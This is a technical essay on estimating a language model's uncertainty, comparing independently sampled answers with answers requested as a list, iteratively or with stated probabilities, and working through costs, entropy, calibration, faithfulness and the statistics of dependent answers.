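# In-context and independently sampled answers as measures of a language model's uncertainty

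## How to get several answers from a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. It picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. To find out how uncertain a model is, people often collect several answers, called candidates, and look at how much they differ. They can ask the question in many separate runs, which produces independent samples because no answer can influence another. They can also ask once for a list of answers, which produces in-context candidates, where each later answer depends on the earlier ones.

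Asking for a list of answers usually takes less compute than repeated runs, and people tend to treat the spread of answers in the list as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The question here is whether the list shows how likely the model would be to give each answer if asked only once. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia in 100 separate runs and answers Canberra 97 times and Sydney three times. If it is asked for five different answers in one list, it has to write Canberra once and then four other cities. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model gives Canberra a one in five chance. The same mistake is much harder to spot in a list of five diagnoses or five inflation forecasts.

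*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical use of these methods, in which a system computes a confidence score for an answer and returns "I do not know" if the score is below a threshold. The system withholds some correct answers if the method overstates the model's uncertainty, and returns some wrong ones if the method understates it.

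### From tokens to answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The loop stops when the draw lands on a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. As Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out, this is why methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly: a classifier has one distribution over a fixed set of labels, while a language model has a new one at every step. The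 probability of a whole response y, made of the tokens z₁ to zₘ, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₘ | x, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁)

A response whose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 therefore has probability 0.4.

Different responses can give the same answer, as "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" do. The probability of an answer is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that give it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the sum also covers every chain of reasoning that could lead to that answer. This sum has too many terms to compute directly, so researchers estimate it from samples. From here on, "output distribution" means the probability of each possible answer from a model, given a fixed prompt, fixed sampling settings and an otherwise empty context.

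The best known of those settings is temperature, written T. The software divides every logit by T before applying the softmax, so lowering T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

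Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often gives different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses varied because the server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. After the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all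 1,000 texts were identical. Variation at temperature 0 is therefore a poor guide to the output distribution, because it depends on the server's load as well as on how close the top tokens are in probability.

Users cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's programming interface returns an error if a user sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the company's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the restriction also applies to those 2026 models. For an outsider, such a model's output distribution is the one at the provider's settings.

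Apart from what it learned in training, a model can draw only on its context window while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines this as the text a model "can look back on and reference when generating new text". It includes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Claude Fable 5.1 has a context window of a million tokens, of which one request can produce up to 128,000, so the model can write a long list of answers in which each can affect the next.

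Models also differ in their training. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Anthropic notes that base models are not naturally good at following instructions. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and to produce answers that raters or graders score highly. Nearly all models the public uses are post-trained, and many of them concentrate their output on one or a few answers even when many would be acceptable, an effect called mode collapse.

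### Four ways to ask

The plainest protocol sends the same prompt n times in n separate contexts:

yᵢ ~ p(y | x), for i = 1, …, n

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The prompt could be "Tell a joke about coffee", which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example throughout. Asking again within the same chat does not give an independent sample, because the chat still contains the first joke. The agreement rate, which the literature often calls self-consistency, is the share of independent samples that give the same answer. Measuring it takes some judgement about which texts count as the same answer. According to Xia and colleagues, one common method groups two texts together if each implies the other.

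A list prompt asks for several answers in one output, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee":

yᵢ ~ p(y | x_list, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This differs from the first formula in two places. The earlier answers now stand to the right of the bar, and the prompt itself has changed from x to x_list, so even the first joke on the list need not follow the output distribution for a single joke. The wording of x_list can matter a good deal. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, gave Qwen3 models school mathematics problems and asked for "multiple different solutions", without saying how many. They got between two and four usable solutions on average. A prompt like that asks for difference outright, and some of the spread in the list is then obedience to the prompt. (The solutions did come out more varied than independent samples, mostly with similar accuracy.)

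The answers on a list can also be linked by shared reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Independent samples each have their own thinking, whereas a model producing a list writes one chain of thinking and then all the answers, as Troshin and colleagues observe of their setup. A mistake in that chain may affect every answer on the list, so the answers can agree more than those from separate runs would have.

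Iterative prompting asks for one answer at a time and shows the model the answers already given:

y₁ ~ p(y | x), and then yᵢ ~ p(y | x_iter, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here the first answer is an ordinary sample from the output distribution, and only the later answers depend on earlier ones. Troshin and colleagues paste the existing solutions into a new prompt and tell the model that its solution "must be different from the ones already provided", though the final answer may be the same. *Verbalized Sampling* has a version that uses a single conversation, in which the first turn asks for a joke about coffee and each later turn asks for another.

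Finally, a distribution prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each:

(y₁, q₁), …, (yₖ, qₖ) ~ p(· | x_dist)

One method is to prompt the model for several answers together with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues called this verbalized sampling, a name that others now use, and their example prompt is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt, which requests k responses in a structured format, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1 "relative to the full distribution", and then instructs the model to sample the responses at random from that distribution. When the possible answers are known in advance, as in a survey with fixed options, the prompt can request only the probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) use this form, among others, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot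 Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

The model generates each number qᵢ as text. It writes "0.18" after a joke token by token, just as it wrote the joke, and the number is not read from the logits. A probability that a model writes for an answer is a stated confidence (often called "verbalized confidence" in the literature), and experiments are needed to determine whether it matches any other measure.

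Researchers also mix the protocols. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality drops when one call has to produce too many candidates, so its experiments collect N answers in batches of k, which takes N/k calls, rounded up. For example, twenty jokes in batches of five take four calls. An analyst who pools all twenty should remember that the jokes depend on one another only within a batch.

### What each way costs

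Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table below applies these prices to an invented but ordinary case with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten answers of 200 tokens each, and 2,000 tokens of thinking per call, charged as output. The distribution prompt needs about ten more tokens per answer to state its probability.

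| Protocol | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 10 | 10,000 | 22,000 | $1.20 |
| List prompt | 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | $0.21 |
| Iterative prompting | 10 | 19,000 | 22,000 | $1.29 |
| Distribution prompt | 1 | 1,000 | 4,100 | $0.22 |

The list costs about a sixth as much as the independent samples, and of the 99 cents it saves, 90 come from thinking once instead of ten times. Repeating the prompt adds much less to the cost, and would add even less with caching, where the provider stores a prompt and charges only $0.25 per million tokens to read it again. The list may well cost somewhat more than this comparison suggests, because a model could think for longer when it has ten answers to prepare. The comparison also leaves out time. Independent samples can all run at once on separate hardware, whereas in iterative prompting each request has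 to wait for the previous answer.

Making several calls costs more money than making one, but is usually thought to give a better estimate. Kang and colleagues write that methods that compare several outputs use more computation than methods that need only one, but are often more reliable, and that the scores become steadier as the number of samples grows. If a list of ten answers worked as well, there would be little reason to pay for ten calls.

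### Measures

Entropy, total variation distance and KL divergence describe distributions. In the formulas, p and q are two distributions over the same answers, and pⱼ is the probability of answer j under p.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, measures how spread out a distribution is. The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat (about 1.44 bits) with natural logarithms. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 split has 0.88 bits, and a model that always gives the same answer has 0. Entropy does not depend on which answer is right, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer also has an entropy of 0.

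Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for distributions that share no answer. In one test, Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It wrote A in all 200 calls, so the distance was 0.30. Total variation distance can also measure faithfulness, which is how well a model's report of its answers matches its own output distribution.

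The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by the ratio of their probabilities: KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ). For p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.12 bits. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite when q assigns probability 0 to an answer that has positive probability under p. For example, if p is the 70/30 target and q is the distribution of a model that never writes B, KL(p‖q) is infinite, while the total variation distance is 0.30.

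The other measures compare confidences with the truth, so they need questions with known answers. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.9, ten have a confidence of 0.6, and six of each ten are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

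The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so one correct and one wrong answer at that confidence give an average of 0.41. Stating 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two main measures in the evaluation by Xia and colleagues. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If the correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order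 of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it, though it may ruin the calibration. Conversely, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

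## Which distribution the answers are meant to reveal

Total variation distance and calibration error both compare a model's answers with a reference, but people who speak of "the model's uncertainty" do not always mean the same reference. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates written text may well write "heads" more often than that, because its training data favours the word. A model meant to predict the next toss should write "heads" every time, which would make it right 60% of the time. Calling heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest would make it right only 52% of the time. Someone betting on the coin needs the 60% figure itself. Each of these is a sensible thing to want from a model, but one set of output probabilities cannot supply all three.

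### Four targets

Repeated runs directly estimate the output distribution for the plain question. This distribution matters to anyone who sees one answer and wants to know whether another run would have given a different one.

The pretraining distribution is what the base model learned about how text continues. Wagner and Abend point out that training with rewards moves a model away from it. Each reward scores a single response, so a model maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Some spread remains because developers penalize the model for moving too far from the earlier model. People who want varied stories or training data often want the pretraining distribution, even if they call it the model's uncertainty.

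World frequencies are facts about people or events, such as the share of voters who would choose each option in a survey. Researchers now try to simulate such surveys with language models, but text can be a poor guide to world frequencies. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow.

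Each answer has its own probability of being correct, and these probabilities need not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities in a distribution over answers. All 50 states are correct answers to "Name a US state", so their probabilities of being correct add up to 50.

### Faithfulness and calibration

A report of the output distribution is perfectly faithful if the probability q(y) it gives each answer equals the model's own probability p(y | x). Unlike calibration, faithfulness does not depend on which answers are correct.

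Suppose a model gives the same answer in every run to each of 100 questions, and 60 of its answers are right. If it states 100% confidence every time, its reports are perfectly faithful to its output distribution, but its expected calibration error is 0.4. If it states 60% every time and leaves 40% for other answers, its calibration error is 0, but the total variation distance between its reports and its output distribution is 0.4. This model's reports can't be both faithful and calibrated, because its output distribution is overconfident. The 60% is more useful for deciding how far to trust an answer, and the 100% for predicting whether the model will answer differently in another run.

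Research on faithfulness mostly concerns wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) splits a response into assertions and compares the decisiveness of each assertion's wording with the model's confidence in it. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is faithful if the model often gives other years, whether or not 1961 is right. (The SelfReflect metric, from 2025, applies a similar standard to a model's written summary of its possible answers.) A common score is 1 − |D − C|, where D is decisiveness and C is the model's confidence, both between 0 and 1. When this score is averaged over confidence levels, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

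Such scores depend heavily on how the researcher estimates C. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the confidence of reasoning steps in three ways. For QwQ-32B, which answered 11% of a set of expert-level exam questions correctly, the average confidence was 0.82 from internal activations, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling the steps. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement among three popular scores used to pick out the most uncertain tenth of a set of questions. For any two scores, both picked between 8% and 22% of the questions that either one picked. Chen and colleagues argue that all these scores measure internal consistency, so they miss a "confident hallucination", a wrong answer that the model gives every time. This is a serious objection to using agreement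 to measure correctness, but not to using it to estimate the output distribution, which does contain the wrong answer.

### The argument from the list

The case for reading uncertainty off a list is tempting because each step sounds harmless:

1. The answers on the list are draws from the model.
2. The draws follow the model's output distribution for the question.
3. So the spread of the answers is the model's uncertainty.

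The model samples each answer from p(yᵢ | x_list, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), not from p(y | x), so the claim that the answers follow the output distribution does not hold as stated.

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) found a sign of this using 2,042 questions that each have several correct answers. On questions that needed reasoning, the models put more probability on their top choice for later answers in a list than for the first, and in some models the average exceeded 0.9. Someone who took those probabilities as a measure of confidence would conclude that the models became more certain as the list went on.

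The claim would hold if the list prompt left the distribution of the first answer unchanged, so that p(y₁ | x_list) = p(y₁ | x), and earlier answers made no difference to later ones, so that p(yᵢ | x_list, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = p(yᵢ | x_list). A list would then be as good as separate runs. For some purposes, a weaker condition would be enough. If the answers at each position followed the output distribution when averaged over many lists, pooling the lists would give each answer's share correctly, though any single list could be far off. The way language models work doesn't guarantee even this weaker condition, so researchers have to check it for a given model and kind of question by comparing lists with independent samples.

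A prompt that asks for different answers violates even the weaker condition. Suppose the model that answers Canberra 97% of the time and Sydney 3% of the time follows such a prompt in the most orderly way, drawing its first answer from the output distribution and then redrawing until it gets a different one. Every list of two then contains each city once, so the entropy of the list is 1 bit, while that of the output distribution is 0.19 bits. The order of the answers would still be informative, since Canberra would come first in 97% of lists, but estimating that percentage takes many lists, and asking the plain question that many times would work just as well.

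### Doubt and variety

The last step of the argument infers a model's uncertainty from the spread of its answers. Even a perfect estimate of the output distribution would not settle whether that inference is valid. The table applies the four targets to three awkward questions, with invented figures for the output distribution.

| Question | Output distribution | Pretraining distribution | World frequencies | Probability of being correct |
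|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" (half known) | Canberra 50%, Sydney 50% | The mix of claims in text | Canberra is the only capital | Canberra 100%, Sydney 0% |
| "Name a US state" | Texas 50%, California 50% | All 50 states, some far more often than others | The shares of people who would name each state | 100% for every state |
| "When did *The Office* end?" | 2013 in every run | The mix of dates in text | The shares of askers who mean the American or the British series | Depends on which series the asker means |

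The output distributions for the capital and the state both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the model lacks knowledge only about the capital. For *The Office* the entropy is 0, even though the model can't know which series the asker means. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. They call uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain even with full knowledge, such as the spread over several valid answers. The boundary depends on what one takes as given. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty is aleatoric until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, a model that has to answer at once can't reduce the uncertainty about *The Office*, but a model that can ask which series the asker means can remove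 it.

Anyone who knows which answers are correct can separate the two kinds. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) uses this formula:

total entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy

The epistemic part is the entropy when all the correct answers count as one, and the aleatoric part is the entropy among the correct answers alone. Suppose a model has to name a princess in the film *Frozen* and answers Elsa 40% of the time, Anna 40% and Olaf, who is a snowman, 20%. The epistemic entropy is 0.72 bits, the aleatoric entropy is 1 bit, and the total is 0.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.52 bits.

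A model's epistemic uncertainty cannot be determined from its output distribution without knowing the correct answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a slightly different definition of epistemic uncertainty, KL(p*‖p), which is the divergence between the true distribution of answers p* and the model's distribution p. For any p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero if p* equals p. If the only correct answer is the one the model gives the lowest probability, which is at most 1/K, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. The model's output distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the outputs can distinguish them. This limit applies to both independent samples and lists, and taking more samples does not remove it.

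When a question has exactly one correct answer, high entropy guarantees epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot have put much on the right answer. Tomov and colleagues tested how well several scores rank questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the entropy over distinct answers scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one correct answer. On two sets of questions with several correct answers, it scored 0.52 to 0.59 on one set and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other.

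These tests base the true distribution on how often facts appear in Wikipedia, which gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. By this standard, a model that answers Elsa 95% of the time has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.56 bits, even though either name is a correct answer when someone asks for one princess. Because the counts are a proxy for the training text, the tests measure how far a model has moved from written usage. This is closer to measuring its distance from the pretraining distribution than to measuring whether its answers are correct.

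Yang and colleagues got an apparently opposite result. They drew five responses to each question and scored how similar the responses were. Averaged over five models, these scores predicted correctness about as well for questions with several correct answers (an AUROC of 0.78) as for questions with one (0.79). The prompts probably explain the difference. Yang and colleagues asked for all the correct answers at once, so a model that had learned them all would give the same set in every run, whereas Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer, so a model that had learned several could vary its answer without being uncertain. Asking for the complete set is a good use of a list, but this method measures uncertainty by comparing lists across separate runs, not by the spread within one list.

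*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares the cases more directly, using 539 questions that each come in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one that lacks the context needed to answer it. It tested how well 16 uncertainty scores identified the responses to reject from five models, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. All 16 did worse on average when there were several correct answers. The performance of entropy over distinct answers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and that of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. If N valid answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and a score of log N, so a question with any of the 50 states as a valid answer produces 5.6 bits of apparent doubt. Questions that lacked context had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification, and settled on one reading so consistently that they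 appeared more certain than when they were simply wrong. The five models are older, but a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline.

Ambiguity is also more common than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although Tomov and colleagues used TriviaQA as their unambiguous case. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give an example from another dataset, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. They found that uncertainty scores predict errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

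*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a question's ambiguity without using answers. The method prompts a model for possible clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the entropy over the groups. This avoids two errors that can arise when ambiguity is measured from answers. A model that has learned only one date for *The Office* may give it for both series, so the question looks unambiguous. A model that is sensitive to wording may also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which looks like ambiguity. The method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.633, slightly better than the 0.609 of the best method based on answers, but both figures are closer to chance than to reliable detection. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) instead puts an answer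 in the prompt and tests whether the model copies it. A small model did so for facts it could have learned, but not when the answers were random.

### Whether the plain prompt is special

One could object to using the plain prompt as the standard, as the discussion so far does. A model has no distribution over answers until someone gives it a prompt, and p(y | x_list) is as much the model's distribution as p(y | x) is. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the prompt as the design of an experiment, so the measured distribution is a property of the whole design, including the order of the evidence and the phrases that the model may use in reply. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, likewise define the entropy of responses separately for each prompt, and prove under idealised assumptions that it falls as the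 prompt includes more relevant information. Some of the uncertainty attributed to a model is therefore due to a vague prompt.

The objection is right that no distribution belongs to the model alone, but whoever deploys the model determines which prompt matters. If a medical app sends one question and displays one diagnosis, the chance that another run would have displayed a different diagnosis depends on that prompt and those settings. A list of five diagnoses is evidence about that chance only if the conditions above hold. If the app displays all five, the distribution to study is the distribution of lists. When users word the same question differently, the distribution to estimate is an average over their prompts, weighted by how often they use each. For example, if half of them use a wording that gets Canberra 97% of the time and half use one that gets it 85%, the figure to estimate is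 91%.

The reply that appeals to deployment does not help someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct. Australia's capital is the same whatever the prompt, so there is no special reason to prefer the plain prompt for that purpose. A list with stated probabilities could be a better guide to correctness even if it misrepresents the output distribution.

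## What dependence between answers does to an uncertainty estimate

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty from a set of answers is to count how often each one occurs. If the answers are sampled independently, their shares approach the model's output distribution as the number of samples grows. In a list, the earlier answers can bias the shares away from that distribution, or leave them correct on average but much noisier than the number of answers suggests. Collecting more lists reduces the noise but does not correct the bias.

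### When the shares are unbiased

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole list is

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x_list) = p(y₁ | x_list) × p(y₂ | x_list, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x_list, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Adding this up over everything the other positions might hold gives mᵢ(a), the probability that position i holds answer a. Let f(a) be the share of the n positions that hold a. Its expected value is the average of these probabilities:

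E[f(a)] = (m₁(a) + … + mₙ(a)) / n

So f(a) is an unbiased estimate of p(a | x) exactly when the mᵢ(a) average to p(a | x), whether or not the answers are independent. For example, if a model drew its first answer from the output distribution and copied it nine times, f(a) would still equal p(a | x) on average.

### Avoidance

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and a prompt asks for a list of three different ones. Each answer then makes up 1/3 of the list, so the list's entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats. The number of answers requested determines this value, which is the same whether the model's output distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.90 nats, or (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.11 nats.

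Shorter lists are less biased, but pooling them does not remove the bias. Suppose a model draws its first answer from three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then redraws until it gets a different one. As more of these two-answer lists are pooled, the shares approach 46%, 39% and 15% rather than the correct 60%, 30% and 10%.

The order of the answers can still carry information, as it did with Canberra and Sydney. When a model draws without replacement in this way, the probability of the order A, B, C is p(A) × p(B) / (1 − p(A)), and the other orders follow the same pattern.

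| Order | Output distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Output distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| A, C, B | 15.0% | 49.0% |
| B, A, C | 25.7% | 0.99% |
| B, C, A | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| C, A, B | 6.7% | 0.99% |
| C, B, A | 3.3% | 0.01% |

A single list in the order A, B, C is almost as likely under one distribution as under the other, so it provides almost no evidence about which is right. Ten lists provide much more, because the probability that all ten begin with A is 82% under the second distribution but only 0.6% under the first. The later positions also help, since B comes second in 75% of the lists that begin with A under the first distribution and in 50% under the second.

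All this assumes that the model draws without replacement, and there is no reason to expect that it does. A model that always lists its answers from most to least likely would give A, B, C every time under the first distribution. The order would then show how the answers rank but not how much their probabilities differ.

### Anchoring

Now suppose that every position does follow the output distribution on average, but that the answers in a list tend to agree. Write p for p(a | x), and r for the average correlation between two positions, where each position counts as 1 if it holds a and as 0 otherwise. Then

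Var f(a) = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The left-hand bracket is the variance for n independent samples. Survey statisticians call the other factor the design effect, which arises when they interview several people from the same household. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally precise. For ten answers with r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 1.8. A longer list barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. With r = 0.1, ten answers have an effective sample size of 5.3, and the limit is 10.

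A simple rule produces a correlation of exactly 0.5 between any two answers in a list. The model draws its first answer from the output distribution. For each later answer, it either copies one of the earlier answers or makes a fresh draw from the distribution, with each earlier answer and the fresh draw equally likely to be chosen. It copies an earlier answer with probability 1/2 at the second position, 2/3 at the third and 9/10 at the tenth. If p(A) is 0.7, every position holds A with probability 0.7, but the share of A in a list of ten has a standard deviation of 0.34, against 0.14 for ten independent samples. Many of the lists are nearly all A or nearly all B. Pooling 55 such lists (550 answers) gives a standard deviation of 0.046, the same as 100 independent samples.

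Correlation between the answers in a list can cancel the list's price advantage. In the comparison above, an independent sample cost 12 cents and a list of ten answers cost 21 cents. At r = 0.5, the list also costs about 12 cents per effective answer. The list is better value only if the correlation is lower than that and the shares are unbiased.

Lists can agree with each other and still be biased. If every list contains three distinct answers out of three possible ones, each answer's share is always 1/3, so the estimated shares have zero variance across lists but the same error every time.

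Entropy needs more care than the shares do, because small samples underestimate it on average and correlation between answers makes the underestimate larger. Two independent samples from an even split between two answers agree half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits when the true value is 1. With r = 0.5, the samples agree 75% of the time and the average falls to 0.25 bits. An analyst with many lists should therefore pool the answers and compute one entropy instead of averaging the entropies of the separate lists.

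### When order does not matter

The hat has a property that makes its dependence fairly benign. With p(A) = 0.7, the sequences A, A, B and A, B, A and B, A, A each have a probability of 5.95%. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering the answers never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if it arose in two steps: chance picks a distribution θ once, and then every answer is an independent draw from θ. In symbols, with μ as the distribution from which θ comes,

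p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θ(y₁) × … × θ(yₙ) μ(dθ)

The answers depend on one another only because they share θ. In a long list from the hat, the share of A settles near that list's θ(A), which varies from list to list and averages 0.7. The correlation r equals the variance of θ(A) divided by p(1 − p), so r measures how much θ(A) varies between lists.

Dependence between answers could make them more informative than independent ones. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way until someone tosses it. A single toss of either has a 50% chance of heads, so predicting only one toss ahead cannot distinguish them. Predicting a sequence of tosses can, because coin B's predicted tosses all agree. By analogy, a model that is unsure whether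 Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney might write lists that are all Canberra or all Sydney, while a model that has to name any US state might mix Texas and California within a list. Independent samples would show an even split in both cases.

The analogy has two limits. First, variation in θ between lists would show the model's own doubt, not its errors. Second, the analogy doesn't cover a model that avoids repeating its earlier answers. A request for different answers produces a negative correlation between them, which is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence because the variance of θ cannot be negative.

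Exchangeability is a stronger property than ignoring the order of the items in the context when predicting the next one. Developers have built models with the weaker property, and Mittal and colleagues prove that it does not guarantee exchangeability. For example, when a model draws answers without replacement, the next answer depends only on which answers it has already given, not on their order. Yet with an output distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over A, B and C, the order A, B, C has a probability of 45% and the order C, B, A has a probability of 3.3%.

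### The martingale test

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which researchers can test. A model first predicts the next item from some data. Then, starting from the same data, it generates several items and predicts the one after those. This later prediction may differ from the first in any single run, but its average over many runs should equal the first, because the model's own output contains no new information.

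Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. If the forecast for patient 51 shifts systematically after the model has generated some other patients, the model is treating its own output as new evidence, which they call an "introspective hallucination". In one experiment, they gave several models, all now old, 50 outcomes, each 0 or 1, and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 outcomes, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they fell outside it more often. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the 0/1 data, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3, possibly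 because of training to follow instructions.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail such tests and ask how much the failure worsens their predictions. They measure the loss as the KL divergence between a model's next prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. With 256 examples in the context and two possible outcomes, the loss was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. With four possible outcomes, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples never increases the expected loss. These losses are small, but the examples came from outside the model. In a list, the model reads its own answers, so an early error affects everything after it. Falck and colleagues similarly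 note that if each step in a long run has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 steps does is 63%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a list of answers in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, one letter per line, and read the probability of each option from the logits at every step. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They compare this drift to a simulation's "burn-in", the early steps that statisticians discard, and treat the settled distribution as the model's true belief.

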